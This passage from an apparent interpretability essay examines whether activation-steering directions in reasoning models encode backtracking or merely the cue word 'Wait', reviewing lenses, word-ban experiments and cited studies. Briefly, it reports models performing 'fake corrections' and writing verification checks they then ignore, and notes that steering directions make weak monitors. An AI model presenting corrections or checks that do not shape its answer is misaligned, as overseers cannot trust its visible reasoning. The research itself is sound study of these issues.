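The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, includes those layers approximately. It uses a matrix $J_\ell$, the average derivative of the final activation with respect to the activation at layer $\ell$. Ignoring the final rescaling step, a small push along $\mathbf{v}$ changes the score for "Wait" by about

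$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}} \cdot J_\ell\,\mathbf{v}$$

The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, so that later layers change nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also discusses the tuned lens, which applies to each layer a correction trained to match the model's final output. Because the correction is fitted to correlations, the tuned lens could output "Wait" for a direction that only tends to precede the word.

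The Jacobian lens also has limits. It averages over contexts and misses anything nonlinear. Barez and colleagues report that its readings are noisy in early layers and most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Layer 10 of Llama's 32 layers falls before that range, at 31%. The useful range may be different in Llama, but I wouldn't conclude much from a blank reading at layer 10.

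Timing is another reason to expect the logit lens to show nothing. The direction comes from activations about ten tokens before the backtracking, where the next token is usually an ordinary mid-sentence word. A direction that only predicted "Wait" ten tokens ahead would not need to make "Wait" more likely as the next token. The logit lens would show nothing for either that direction or one that represents a real backtracking strategy, so it can't distinguish them.

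How well the logit lens predicts steering seems to depend on the task. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested completions with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". Across 24 sets of such prompts, the logit lens's best accuracy at finding the answer correlated with the largest steering effect (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the logit lens found none of the answers, steering had no effect. The layer-10 backtracking direction is unusual by that standard because it steers well with no visible link to the output. This is some evidence that it does more than promote a word.

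In a contrasting case, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*) used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. By the final layer, the average changes caused by vectors from different layers were quite similar, with cosines of at least 0.75, except for the last layer's own vector, at about 0.21. As they passed through the intermediate layers, however, these changes were nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. An early vector can therefore shift the output in much the same way as a later one without resembling it.

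The last layer's vector was easier to interpret. Its top token was "To", and appending "To" to each prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain. The logit lens is most convincing when it produces a word like this, because researchers can then add the word to the prompt and measure its effect.

### The steering evidence

There is no doubt that the layer-10 direction makes the reasoning model write "wait" more often, because Ward and colleagues measured its success by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". What remains unclear is whether the model also backtracks more. They compared the keyword with GPT-4o's sentence labels at several steering strengths:

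| Steering strength | Keyword sentences that GPT-4o called backtracking | GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that had the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

The keyword became a less reliable sign of backtracking as steering got stronger. Suppose strength 12 doubled the number of keyword sentences from 100 to 200. The number that GPT-4o labeled as backtracking would rise from 63 to 95, so about two thirds of the added sentences would not have that label. Including backtracking sentences without the keyword, total backtracking would rise by about 55%, compared with 100% for keyword sentences.

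GPT-4o may have been too strict. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they judged about 83% of the keyword sentences to be real backtracking. GPT-4o had labeled some of them as something else, such as uncertainty. But the 83% is an overall figure, so it doesn't show whether the sentences added under strong steering were as likely to be real backtracking as the rest.

Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" more often, and the text stayed coherent. Ward and colleagues call this effect nontrivial in the paper, but in their online summary they describe it as slight and much smaller than the effect of their direction. Noise represents neither backtracking nor a cue word, so why would it have any effect?

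Noise may make the model write something wrong, which the model then corrects. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B with SAE features unrelated to the question. In 7.4% of responses the model broke off and started again, often with a phrase like "wait, that's not right". It never did so in 7,892 responses without steering. When the researchers gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, so the off-topic text seems to be enough to trigger the correction. Smaller models did this much less, though none of those tested was a reasoning model.

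A backtracking direction could also work by causing errors, but Ward and colleagues' other comparisons make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Their direction had a much larger effect than amplifying the model's own activations, adding the overall mean activation, or adding directions computed from deduction or problem-setup sentences. These interventions also disturb the model with vectors from real activations.

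The lack of effect on the base model is also evidence that the direction doesn't directly promote "Wait", because that should have affected both models. However, the researchers counted only "wait" and "hmm", so they would have missed it if the base model had responded by writing "This is incorrect" and changing its approach.

The direction did poorly as a probe. It was active on tokens throughout the traces, sometimes where no backtracking followed, and was sometimes inactive when the model did backtrack. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that trigger backtracking. They also tested whether it represents uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

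A direction can steer well and still detect badly, so anyone who wants to use a steering direction as a monitor has to test how well it detects. A difference of means guarantees that the average projection differs between the two sets, but detection also depends on how much the projections vary within each set. If the averages differ by 0.3 standard deviations and the projections are normally distributed, the AUC is only 0.58.

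### Fitting a rival direction

The simplest rival is the output matrix's row for "Wait". This is the direction that the logit lens looks for, so it shares the lens's weakness in middle layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a version that takes the later layers into account:

$$\mathbf{d}_{\text{Wait}} = \frac{J_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}}}{\lVert J_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{Wait}}\rVert}$$

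To first order, this direction has the largest average effect on the score for "Wait" of any direction of the same length. Researchers can add it to the activations or remove it from them, just as they can with a backtracking direction.

A third option is to fit the cue-prediction direction to data, by subtracting the mean activation where $p_{\text{cue}}$ is low from the mean where it is high. This direction can capture the prediction however it is represented at the layer where the means are computed. For a fair comparison, it should come from the same layer, token positions and number of examples as the backtracking direction.

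*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for tool calling, where a language model uses an external tool, such as a weather service, by writing its name. The researchers averaged activations over requests for each tool and used the difference between two averages to switch the model from one tool to another. Adding this difference might only have raised the score of the target tool's name, so they built a second direction from the output weights of the tool names and tested both layer by layer, scaled to the same length.

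The steering direction switched more calls than the rival direction in the middle layers of all three models, but no more than the rival direction at the last layer. The researchers then removed the part of the steering direction that lay along any of the 15 tools' output directions and rescaled the rest to the original length. After this change, 92–100% of the steering direction's switches remained at the layers where its advantage had been biggest, but at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer.

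The middle-layer result is good evidence that the direction does more than add to a name's final score. But the name could be present at those layers in a form that doesn't yet match the output weights, in which case removing the output directions would leave it in place. Comparing the direction with a rival direction fitted to data at the same layer would be a harder test.

#### When the two directions are nearly the same

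For backtracking, a rival fitted to ordinary traces has a serious problem, because the word and the behaviour occur together so often. The invented data of 1,000 sentence ends shows how serious. Suppose the next word being "Wait" adds a vector $\mathbf{w}$ to the activation, backtracking adds a vector $\mathbf{s}$, and the two are perpendicular and equally long. "Wait" comes next in 90% of backtracks and 7.5% of other cases. Backtracking follows in 75% of cases with "Wait" and 2.6% of those without. The two differences of means are then

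$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{back}} = \mathbf{s} + 0.825\,\mathbf{w}, \qquad \mathbf{v}_{\text{cue}} = \mathbf{w} + 0.724\,\mathbf{s}$$

The cosine between the two directions is 0.97. It would be 1 if the model had no representation of backtracking. A researcher who found 0.97 would probably conclude that the backtracking direction was just a "Wait" direction, even though the model in this example represents the strategy as strongly as the word.

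Removing the direction that only predicts the cue word doesn't solve this. The backtracking direction loses three quarters of its length, and the remainder points towards $\mathbf{s}$ and away from $\mathbf{w}$. Steering with the remainder might make the model backtrack more but write "Wait" less often, which would look like a failure if we measured backtracking by counting keywords.

The remedy is to estimate both vectors together, by fitting each activation as

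$$\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}_0 + W\,\mathbf{w} + B\,\mathbf{s} + \text{error}$$

where $W$ is 1 if "Wait" comes next and $B$ is 1 if the model backtracks. Ordinary least squares then separates the two contributions, as long as the labels are right and the effects really do add up. The separation depends on the cases where word and behaviour disagree, so this is another use for silent backtracks and for "Wait" without backtracking. Replacing $W$ with a function of $p_{\text{cue}}$ would also account for cases where "Wait" was likely but the model wrote something else.

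Sampling error makes cosines harder to interpret too. If the true difference of means has length $\delta$, and the errors in one estimate have total variance $N$, two independent estimates of the *same* direction have a cosine of about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + N}$$

If $N$ is half of $\delta^2$, the expected cosine between two separate estimates of the same direction is only 0.67. A cosine of 0.65 between the backtracking direction and a cue-word direction fitted to separate examples would then be about what we'd expect if the two directions were identical. Researchers can find the highest cosine to expect by fitting the backtracking direction twice, once on each half of the problems. They should also fit the cue-word direction on different problems from the backtracking direction, because shared examples give the two directions shared errors.

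### Backtracking and confidence at proposed answers

Cheng and colleagues compared several directions in Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1. They made the comparisons at the last token of each sentence in which the model proposed an answer, using questions from five maths, science and general-knowledge benchmarks.

Their commitment direction is the mean activation at final proposals minus the mean at earlier proposals, after which the model kept reasoning. They use the reverse of this direction as their backtracking direction. For the confidence direction, they read activations at the end of the question that asks for a 0–9 rating and subtracted the mean for low ratings from the mean for high ratings. These labels did not depend on whether the model later backtracked.

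They also fitted a comparison direction to the probability of seven cue words, including "Wait", "But" and "However". For most proposals this probability was below 10% or above 90%, so they split the cases at 50%. For a fourth direction, they refitted the confidence direction using high and low ratings from similar positions in the trace.

They added and subtracted each direction at a single token and measured the effect on cue-word probability and stated confidence. The table gives the difference between the results of adding and subtracting. For example, subtracting Olmo's confidence direction raised cue-word probability by 36.1 percentage points and adding it lowered the probability by 22.4, a difference of 58.5 points.

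| Model | Direction | Cue-word probability (points) | Stated confidence (0–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.08 |
| Olmo 3 | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.72 |
| Olmo 3 | Cue-word probability | 78.6 | 0.41 |
| Olmo 3 | Confidence, position balanced | 50.6 | 4.69 |
| Qwen 3 | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.22 |
| Qwen 3 | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.29 |
| Qwen 3 | Cue-word probability | 95.4 | 0.73 |
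| Qwen 3 | Confidence, position balanced | 56.1 | 2.73 |
| R1 distillation | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.56 |
| R1 distillation | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.09 |
| R1 distillation | Cue-word probability | 94.5 | 1.08 |
| R1 distillation | Confidence, position balanced | 69.5 | 6.13 |

The confidence direction changed cue-word probability about as much as the direction fitted to commitment did. The commitment direction barely changed stated confidence. In this it resembles the direction that only predicts the cue word, which had the largest effect on cue-word probability but also had little effect on confidence.

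These are the best results from directions fitted separately on each benchmark. The weakest confidence direction for Olmo, fitted on GPQA Diamond, moved cue-word probability by only 24 points. Commitment directions also varied a lot, so the effect sizes in the table are less reliable than the pattern.

The steering was strong, since the added vector had the same length as an average activation. Disruption alone is still a poor explanation for the confidence results. Random noise might raise the probability of "Wait", but there is no reason to expect that reversing the sign of the noise would lower it.

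#### What the two directions promote

The backtracking end of Olmo's commitment direction promoted "However" and "But", as well as "Therefore", "Thus" and "So". The last three don't signal a change of mind, but they make sense as ways to continue, because the direction contrasts continuing with stopping. The R1 distillation's direction promoted "But" and "However" in English and Chinese, and a Chinese word for "so". Qwen 3's direction promoted two Chinese phrases beginning with "but" among mostly unrelated Russian fragments. "Wait" wasn't in the top ten for any of the three models.

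The confidence directions promoted words about certainty instead. Olmo's promoted "flawless" and "perfected" at one end and "questionable" and "uncertain" at the other. The direction could therefore represent confident vocabulary, so Cheng and colleagues also changed the text directly. They replaced proposals that preceded a cue word with confident sentences, such as "Therefore, my final answer is" followed by the answer. This changed the cue word's probability by between +1 and −6 percentage points, while adding the confidence direction lowered it by 48 to 71 points, which is too large an effect for confident wording in the proposal to explain.

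In the layers around the best steering site, the commitment and confidence directions had an average cosine of 0.028 and a maximum of 0.122. Two unrelated vectors of this size would have a similar average cosine. Confidence directions fitted on different benchmarks had cosines of at least 0.85 with each other, so sampling error in the confidence direction doesn't explain the low cosine between the two directions. The low cosine doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because later layers can turn perpendicular directions into the same output.

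#### Position and the exception

The position-balanced rows in the table show that little of the confidence direction's effect came from position. In the original fit, high-confidence proposals came 27 percentage points later in the trace's sequence of proposals than low-confidence ones, and balancing reduced this gap to about 5 points. The steering effect on stated confidence fell most in Qwen 3, from 4.29 to 2.73.

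The commitment direction had no such control. Its two classes are the last proposal in a trace and earlier proposals, so they always differ in relative position. Researchers could at least match the classes on the number of preceding tokens, by comparing last proposals from short traces with earlier proposals from long ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the directions without steering, by projecting activations onto them. The confidence projection had a rank correlation with commitment of 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen 3, but zero in the R1 distillation, although it still had a correlation of −0.46 with cue-word probability there. The commitment projection had a rank correlation with commitment of about 0.8 in all three models, out of a possible 0.87.

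So in that model the projection tracked the probability of the word but not whether the model stopped, which someone building a backtracking probe would want to avoid. Cheng and colleagues note that the other two models were trained with reinforcement learning and the distilled model was not, but three models are too few to tell whether that matters. They also took the projection at the site that steered best, and another layer might have tracked commitment better. As with the layer-10 direction, steering well did not guarantee that the direction would work well as a probe.

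### What one-way transfer shows

The simplest reading of these results is that confidence affects whether the model continues, which in turn affects the next word. Changing one step in this chain affects only the steps after it. On this reading, the contrast fitted to backtracking yielded something close to the output word, while a cause of backtracking lay in a direction that had not been fitted to backtracking.

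The effects by layer fit this reading. The commitment direction's effect on cue words rose in the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer. The confidence direction's effect peaked in the middle layers and then declined, as one would expect if later layers turn confidence into a choice of word.

Jiang and colleagues provide independent support from Qwen3-8B. Their value direction, fitted to a guessing game, affected stated confidence as well as backtracking. Steering towards low value made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether its partial solution would be correct, and more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it would be *incorrect*. A direction that only promoted the word "yes" would have shifted both answers the same way.

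But backtracking and confidence may be different variables. A model could be sure of an answer and still check it, for example because its training rewarded checking. If the model makes a real internal decision to continue, and confidence influences that decision but isn't influenced by it, then a direction for the decision would affect cue words but not stated confidence, just as the commitment direction did. We should expect this one-way transfer from anything downstream of confidence, whether it is a decision or only a word.

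The way Cheng and colleagues measured transfer also makes a null result more likely. They fitted the commitment direction at the proposals, but tested its effect on confidence by adding it at the end of the confidence question. A decision to continue may have no role at that token. A fairer test would add the direction at the proposal and then ask the confidence question.

The case that the commitment direction only predicts the output word therefore rests on the other evidence: the promoted tokens, the layers where steering works, and the similarity to the cue-word rival. None of this evidence is decisive. A commitment direction that represented a real decision would still contain a large cue-word part, because cue words follow more than half of the earlier proposals and almost none of the final ones. At the last layers, any contrast between these proposals has to reflect the next word.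 Cheng and colleagues don't report the cosine between the commitment direction and the rival, or whether the commitment direction still works with the rival removed from it.

Both directions also changed what the model did over longer stretches. When Cheng and colleagues kept adding the confidence direction after an earlier proposal, the number of further proposals fell by 6.2 in Olmo, 2.0 in Qwen 3 and 4.4 in the distillation. The commitment direction reduced it by 4.4, 2.4 and 6.4. A language-model judge counted the proposals, so the count doesn't rely only on cue words. However, a direction that only made the word "But" less likely could have the same result, because a model that can't easily write "But" after an answer may stop there.

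### Choosing a transfer task without cue words

Predicting stated confidence is a cue-free task, but confidence is a different variable from backtracking. A better transfer task would test backtracking where the model cannot write "Wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* defines backtracking as a lasting change in the leading answer, which suggests such a task. The researcher could have a reasoning model work through multiple-choice questions in short steps with a fixed format, prompt it for an answer after each step, and label each step by whether the leading answer is about to change for good.

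A direction from another model can't be tested in that paper's model, because the two models' activations don't share a coordinate system. But fitting a new direction to that model's internal changes of answer would be informative. The model writes no reasoning, so the new direction couldn't be one that predicts "Wait".

For the transfer test, the researcher should fit the backtracking direction, the direction that only predicts the cue word, and perhaps a confidence direction on ordinary traces, then apply them all to the new task without refitting. It is also worth checking that $p_{\text{cue}}$ stays low, since a model may still assign high probability to "Wait" when the format leaves no room for it.

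| Result on the cue-free task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Backtracking direction predicts changes of answer, cue-word rival doesn't | The direction contains more than the cue word |
| Both predict them about equally well | The rival picked up part of the strategy, or both detect something else, such as difficulty |
| Neither predicts them, but a newly fitted direction does | The original direction depends on the cue word or on the style of ordinary traces |
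| Neither predicts them, and nor does a newly fitted direction | The task gives no usable evidence |

Without the newly fitted direction, a failure to transfer would be hard to interpret, because activations in a rigid format may differ so much from those in ordinary traces that no direction transfers. As a second check, the researcher can fit an unrelated direction on ordinary traces, such as one for whether the current step contains a calculation, and test it in the rigid format. If that direction still works and the backtracking direction doesn't, the change of format is a less likely explanation for the failure.

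## Intervening to see whether the word or the act changes

A direction that predicts a change of answer doesn't necessarily help cause it. Steering can test whether it does, but the result depends on what the researcher counts, and many steering studies count cue words.

### Why more "Wait" proves little

If adding a direction makes a model write "Wait" twice as often, the direction may only have raised that word's score. Counting revisions instead doesn't fully rule this out, because writing "Wait" can itself prompt a revision.

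*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures how well models correct errors. Appending "Wait" raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by the reasoning model R1. It also raised phi-4's accuracy from 32.5% to 70.1%. A direction that only promoted "Wait" could therefore produce many real corrections.

It's less clear that the meaning of "Wait" is responsible. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models grade-school maths problems, each followed by a flawed solution, and appended a single word or marker. The table gives the share of problems the models then got right.

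| Appended text | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| "Additionally" | 44.2% | 57.4% |
| "Wait" | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| End-of-sequence marker | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| "Answer" | 3.7% | 15.7% |

"Additionally" expresses no doubt, yet it outperformed "Wait" in Qwen and nearly matched it in Gemma, so much of the benefit may come from any word that keeps the model working on the problem. The scoring also favoured longer responses, because a response could count as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

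Kou and colleagues added "Wait," after correct steps. In the final OLMo-3 model, it changed no more values than "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4.5 to 2.0). This is consistent with the benchmark, since a correct step leaves nothing to fix, and their automatic rule for spotting changed values was unreliable. Still, the result suggests that any test of "Wait" needs a neutral word for comparison.

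### Crossing steering with a word ban

To separate the word from the act, a researcher can run each problem under four conditions.

| | Cue words allowed | Cue words banned |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | Ordinary behaviour | What the model does without the words |
| Steering | The full effect of the direction | The effect that doesn't need the words |

The ban removes the cue words from the model's choices at every token. If $z_w$ is the model's score for word $w$, the probability of any other word once "Wait" is banned is

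$$P(w \mid w \neq \text{Wait}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{u \neq \text{Wait}} e^{z_u}}$$

The score for "Wait" doesn't appear in this formula, so a direction that changes only that score has no effect under the ban, however strongly the researcher applies it. In practice, a direction will usually change other scores too, including those of substitutes like "Hold on". The ban should therefore cover a broad list of openings, and someone should read the steered traces to see which openings replaced the banned ones.

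Four outcomes are worth recording: the cue rate, the share of planted errors that the model corrects, the share of traces in which its answer changes, and accuracy. *FoE* (2026) separates true correction from refusal to correct and from "fake correction", where the model edits the text but keeps reasoning from the mistake. A judge who reads only the sentence announcing a correction can't tell a true correction from a fake one, so a planted error should count as corrected only if the later steps also use the right number.

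If the researcher adds the direction, the accounts predict the following.

| What the direction does | Cue rate, words allowed | Errors corrected, words allowed | Errors corrected, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes only the banned words | Rises | May rise, because the words prompt checking | No change |
| Promotes a hesitant style | Rises | May rise | May rise, along with other hesitant phrases |
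| Makes the model backtrack | Rises if the model usually opens with a cue | Rises | Rises, with other openings |
| Disrupts the model | May rise | No consistent rise | No consistent rise |

Changed answers should follow the same pattern as corrected errors, except under disruption, when the model may change many answers from right to wrong. Accuracy can rise, fall or stay the same under any of these accounts. With the words banned, subtracting a backtracking direction should still reduce corrections, unlike subtracting a word-only direction.

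Suppose a model corrects 40% of planted errors normally, 60% with steering, and 34% under the ban. If steering under the ban also gives 34%, the whole 20-point effect depended on the words, and if it gives 54%, none of the effect did. A result of 44% would mean that half the effect survived, but with 200 errors per condition, the 95% interval on the remaining 10 points is about ±9.5 points. Halving that interval takes about 800 errors per condition, or fewer if the researcher uses the same problems throughout and the outcomes are similar across conditions.

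The experiment also needs several random directions of the same length, and a direction fitted only to predict cue words. Random noise alone made the model write "Wait" more often in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*.

A null result with the cue words banned is informative only if the model can still backtrack without them. If it can't start a revision without "Wait", for example, even a real backtracking direction will seem to track only the word. The unsteered runs with banned words check whether the model can backtrack. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yu and colleagues tested probably can, since it kept reflecting when they banned its usual openings.

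This design can't separate a decision to backtrack from the doubt that leads to it, because adding either to the model's activations should produce more corrections, with or without the cue words.

### Features chosen for their effect on "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues chose the 50 crosscoder features estimated to raise the probability of "wait" most and the 50 estimated to lower it most. They steered with each feature at ten strengths on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. They began steering just before the model's first "wait".

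When two of the features chosen for *lowering* the word's probability were amplified, the model still opened with "Wait". In one case it then went back to the original problem, and in the other it repeated that it didn't know. A third feature made the model wrap up when amplified and look for another possibility when reversed. The opening word could therefore stay the same while the behaviour after it changed, which is hard to explain if the features affect only the word.

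But some of these behaviours look more like damaged output than reasoning strategies. The example of recalling knowledge drifts from prime numbers to a tip of the week and the latest news, and the uncertain continuation gets stuck on "I don't know how many". Results from a single problem also can't show how reliably a feature produces its behaviour.

Troitskii and colleagues therefore tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, steering only the first 100 tokens. Accuracy was 81% without steering, 79–84% with the three features that lowered the probability of "wait", and 61% with the one that raised it. All four made the responses longer, by a median of 21–45%. A language-model judge scored how closely each response matched the feature's supposed behaviour. The scores ranged from 31 to 83, though the researchers think the judge underestimated the match. They did not compare these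 scores with those from a random feature at the same strength.

### Fewer keywords and shorter traces

In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used steering to save tokens. They split traces at blank lines and labelled a step reflective if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". They then took the difference in mean activations between reflective and other steps, separately for the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer. They used the activations at the first token of each step, which is the cue word itself when a step opens with "Wait".

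They applied the direction only where one step ends and the next begins, skipping the first six and last six layers. (Their formula puts the change on the first token of the new step, and their overview diagram puts it on the blank line before. Only a change at the blank line can affect the opening word.)

On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 used 43.2% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 95.15% to 95.07%. QwQ-32B used 20.9% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 0.34 percentage points. The Llama-8B distillation lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 7.7 on high-school computer science, so the claim of "similar accuracy" holds mainly for the larger models.

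The number of reflective steps also fell steadily, but Yan and colleagues counted them with the same keywords. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, the number of tokens fell by 76% in steps with keywords and by 34% in other steps. The traces got shorter, so the model didn't just replace every "Wait" with another opening and continue as before. But banning the words without steering also shortens traces, so a direction that only suppressed the words could do the same.

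Yan and colleagues checked their keywords against a language-model judge on 28,413 steps from unsteered traces. The judge found 4,917 steps where reflection began, and 41% of them had no keyword, such as one that opened with "Hold on, is that right?" If steering turned some "Wait" steps into steps like this one, the keyword count would fall even though the reflection remained. Running the same check on steered traces would show whether that happened.

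They also recomputed the direction from the judge's labels. The new direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the original, and steering with it saved about as many tokens on GSM8K. This suggests the method is robust to labelling errors, but it's only weak evidence that the direction isn't lexical. In the audit, 59% of the steps the judge labelled reflective contained a keyword, compared with 7% of the rest, so a direction computed from the judge's labels would also encode the keywords.

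*ReflCtrl* covers three of the four conditions in the two-by-two design. Yan and colleagues compared ordinary generation, steering alone and a ban on reflection words alone, but did not combine steering with the ban. For a similar number of tokens, steering reduced accuracy less than the ban did.

### Stopping the correction itself

In an informal experiment, a researcher studied corrections more directly in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1. The researcher cut traces on MATH problems about halfway through and changed the last number to create an error. The researcher then computed a direction at layer 20 of 28 by subtracting the mean activation on the intact traces from the mean on the altered ones. Copying only the component along this direction from one version of a trace to the other reproduced most of the difference between the versions in the scores of words like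 "Wait", "But" and "Actually".

Holding the component at a high value made the model correct itself where there was no mistake. Holding it at a low value made the model ignore mistakes, including a claim that the capital of France is Tokyo, rather than correct them with a different opening word.

That last observation is the kind of evidence the word ban is meant to provide. If the direction only promoted "Wait", suppressing the direction should still let the model write "That's wrong" and correct the error. The direction was also active on the wrong number, well before any correction, and sometimes on errors that the model never corrected. It therefore looks more like error detection than backtracking, and a probe based on it would also flag mistakes that the model doesn't correct.

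However, the evidence is a few examples, with no count of how often suppression stopped a correction. The researcher also selected data in a way that favoured cue words, keeping the 21,000 of about 49,000 pairs of traces in which the error raised the cue words' scores most. The direction may therefore suppress a whole family of openings at once. Most of the direction's effect on those scores came through later layers, which is evidence against a direct push on the output. But later layers also prepare the next word. Du and colleagues, for example, saw "Wait" enter the top 20 candidates at layer 21 of a 7B distillation of R1.

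Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their probe predicted, with an AUC of 0.95, whether Qwen2.5-3B's final answer would be wrong. When they subtracted the probe's direction during generation, accuracy rose by at most 3 percentage points in that model and 4 in the 7B version. When they averaged the 3B model's activations with those from a correct trace, its accuracy fell from 65% to zero. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

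Accuracy was a poor measure for this test. Removing an error signal might stop the model from detecting its mistakes, as in the R1 experiment, but there's little reason to expect that to improve its answers. The collapse to zero looks like damage from mixing incompatible activations. Counting corrections after adding and subtracting the direction would have been a better test of whether the signal affects backtracking.

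### Removing the signal before the pivot

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, makes the strongest claim about timing, which is that models trained with reinforcement learning decide to change course before they produce the word that marks the change. Removing the internal signal behind that decision roughly halved backtracking without changing accuracy. This result held in several model families and on both mathematical and other reasoning.

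The timing alone doesn't rule out the coming-word account. The halving is better evidence against it if the measure of backtracking includes pivots without the usual words. If the measure counts only interruptions such as "Wait" and "Actually", removing a signal for those words could also halve the count.

The paper also divides the process in one model into four parts. A sensor and an evaluator of whether the trajectory is correct feed into a gate, and an actuator then produces the pivot word. The base model already has every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning adds. If this is right, one could remove the pivot word without changing the decision by disabling the actuator, or prevent both by disabling the gate.

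The gate is spread over many dimensions, and only interventions that change many independent directions at once recover it. A single contrastive direction might make the model write "Wait" by acting on the actuator, or lower its confidence by acting on the evaluator. Successful steering with one direction therefore wouldn't show that the direction represents the decision to backtrack, and the model might still make that decision even if the steering failed.

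### Keeping the text the same

For verification, a researcher can keep cue words fixed by steering the model on text it has already written. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the activations over one step of a trace and then asked for the answer. The trace has the same words with and without steering, so a change in the answer can't come from a change in wording.

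They first scored how much each step affects the answer. They altered the numbers in a step slightly and measured the change in the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too:

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\left|\Delta_{\text{intact}}\right| + \left|\Delta_{\text{altered}}\right|\right)$$

Their direction is the mean activation on high-scoring steps minus the mean on low-scoring steps. They tested it on cases where the model had ignored a step with wrong numbers and still answered correctly. On MATH, adding the direction to that step made a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 switch to a wrong answer in 49.8% of these cases, compared with 2.0% for a random vector.

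The reverse test shows why the random vector matters. When a wrong step had misled the model, subtracting the direction restored the right answer in 69.2% of cases, compared with 30.2% for a random vector. For another model, Nemotron, the figures on AIME problems were 91.2% and 76.5%. Without the control, most of that 91.2% would have been wrongly attributed to the direction.

Zhao and colleagues then examined cases where the model had written a correct check but ignored it and answered wrongly. Adding the direction to the check recovered up to about 51% of these. The direction seems to affect whether the model uses a step of any kind, so it isn't a verification direction. Still, the result means a model can write a check without using it. A verification probe may correctly detect such a check, but that doesn't show that the model has taken the check's result into account.

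The studies differ a lot in how well they separate the word from the act.

| Study | Main outcome | Check for substitute words | Random-direction control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troitskii and colleagues | Type of continuation, accuracy and length | Readers saw the continuations for one problem | Not reported |
| Yan and colleagues | Keyword steps, tokens and accuracy | On unsteered traces only | Not reported |
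| R1 error-detection experiment | Cue-word scores, and corrections in a few examples | In those examples | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Changed answers | Unnecessary, as the text is fixed | Yes |

### Why unchanged accuracy doesn't settle it

If suppressing a direction leaves accuracy the same, the direction may still have controlled more than a word. The model may have stopped backtracking without losing accuracy because the backtracking was redundant. *Backtracking is Decorative* argues for something like this. Its title is about whether backtracking is useful, which is a separate question from whether a direction represents it.

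There is good evidence that much of this behaviour is redundant. The models that Cheng and colleagues studied usually kept proposing the same answer. Removing most of those repeats would greatly change the behaviour but would rarely change the final answer. In Qwen3.6-35B, nearly 60% of steps on MATH scored 0.005 or less on Zhao and colleagues' measure, which means that altering them barely affected the answer.

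A model can lose useful backtracking without a visible drop in accuracy. Suppose it gets 85% of problems right, and backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one in 4% of traces and does the reverse in 2%. Removing half of all backtracking at random would then lower accuracy by two percentage points and raise it by one, leaving it at 84%. The standard error on a single run of 500 problems is 1.6 points, so the drop would go unnoticed even though the model had stopped making half of its useful corrections.

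An average can also hide losses on the problems where backtracking matters most. Yan and colleagues divided the MATH-500 problems by how often the Llama-8B distillation solved them without steering. Suppressing reflection lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on the 399 easy problems, 6.8 on the 41 medium ones and only 0.2 on the 60 hard ones. The loss on the hard problems may be underestimated. If the runs used to sort the problems also supplied the baseline, the hard group includes some problems the model failed by chance. Its accuracy on the group should rise a little in new runs even without steering, which would offset a small loss from steering.

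A fall in accuracy wouldn't show that the direction represents backtracking, because a random vector of the same length can also damage the model's reasoning.

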